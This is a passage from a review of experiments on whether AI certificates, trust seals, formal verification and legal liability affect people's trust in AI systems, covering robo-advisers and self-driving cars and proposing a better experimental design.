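Experiments can separate cause and effect better than surveys, but most test certificates rather than liability. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), 520 people in Germany imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much to let an adviser invest. One group got an AI adviser with no assurance, another got one with a TÜV certificate, a third got one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, and a fourth got a human adviser.

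| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Human | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences among the three AI advisers were not statistically significant. People who saw the proof felt they understood the adviser better than people who saw no assurance did, even though few could have followed such a proof. Trust depended far more on whether the imaginary investment then made or lost money than on any certificate. The result may be weak partly because participants were told that certification didn't guarantee correct results, a caveat that real advertisements rarely include.

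Other studies have had mixed results on whether certificates increase trust. *Beyond Black Boxes* found in three studies that a simple label increased people's trust in AI and their intention to use it. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect, but did increase trust in the AI among people who trusted the organisation behind the seal. This suggests that an auditor's reputation matters more than the existence of an audit. If so, liability might slowly build trust in auditors by driving out the careless ones, even if few people know that auditors can be sued.

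These experiments mostly measure whether a label increases trust, and a label can do that even when the trust isn't warranted. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which citations made people trust a chatbot's answer more even when the sources gave it little support. A better test would be to give certificates both to systems that deserve them and to systems that don't, then check whether people can tell the difference.

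There is very little direct evidence on liability, and most of it concerns self-driving cars. *The Twofold Role of Legal Liability Misattribution* (2023) asked 1,524 people in China how they would divide liability between driver and manufacturer for a fatal crash caused jointly by a distracted driver and a faulty automated system. The researchers then randomly told them how the law had divided it and measured how willing they were to buy such a car. That willingness may depend as much on who people expect to pay as on how safe they think the car is. In March 2026, Cho registered a plan for a larger experiment, *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, in which some of the 4,200 participants assigned to its legal part would learn about the purposes of tort law before judging an accident.

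Neither design tests whether the right to sue a frontier developer or its auditor makes people's trust more accurate. An experiment could test this by varying an AI system's real error rate separately from the user's chance of compensation. If liability made trust more accurate, a higher chance of compensation would lead people to rely more on an accurate system but not on an inaccurate one.
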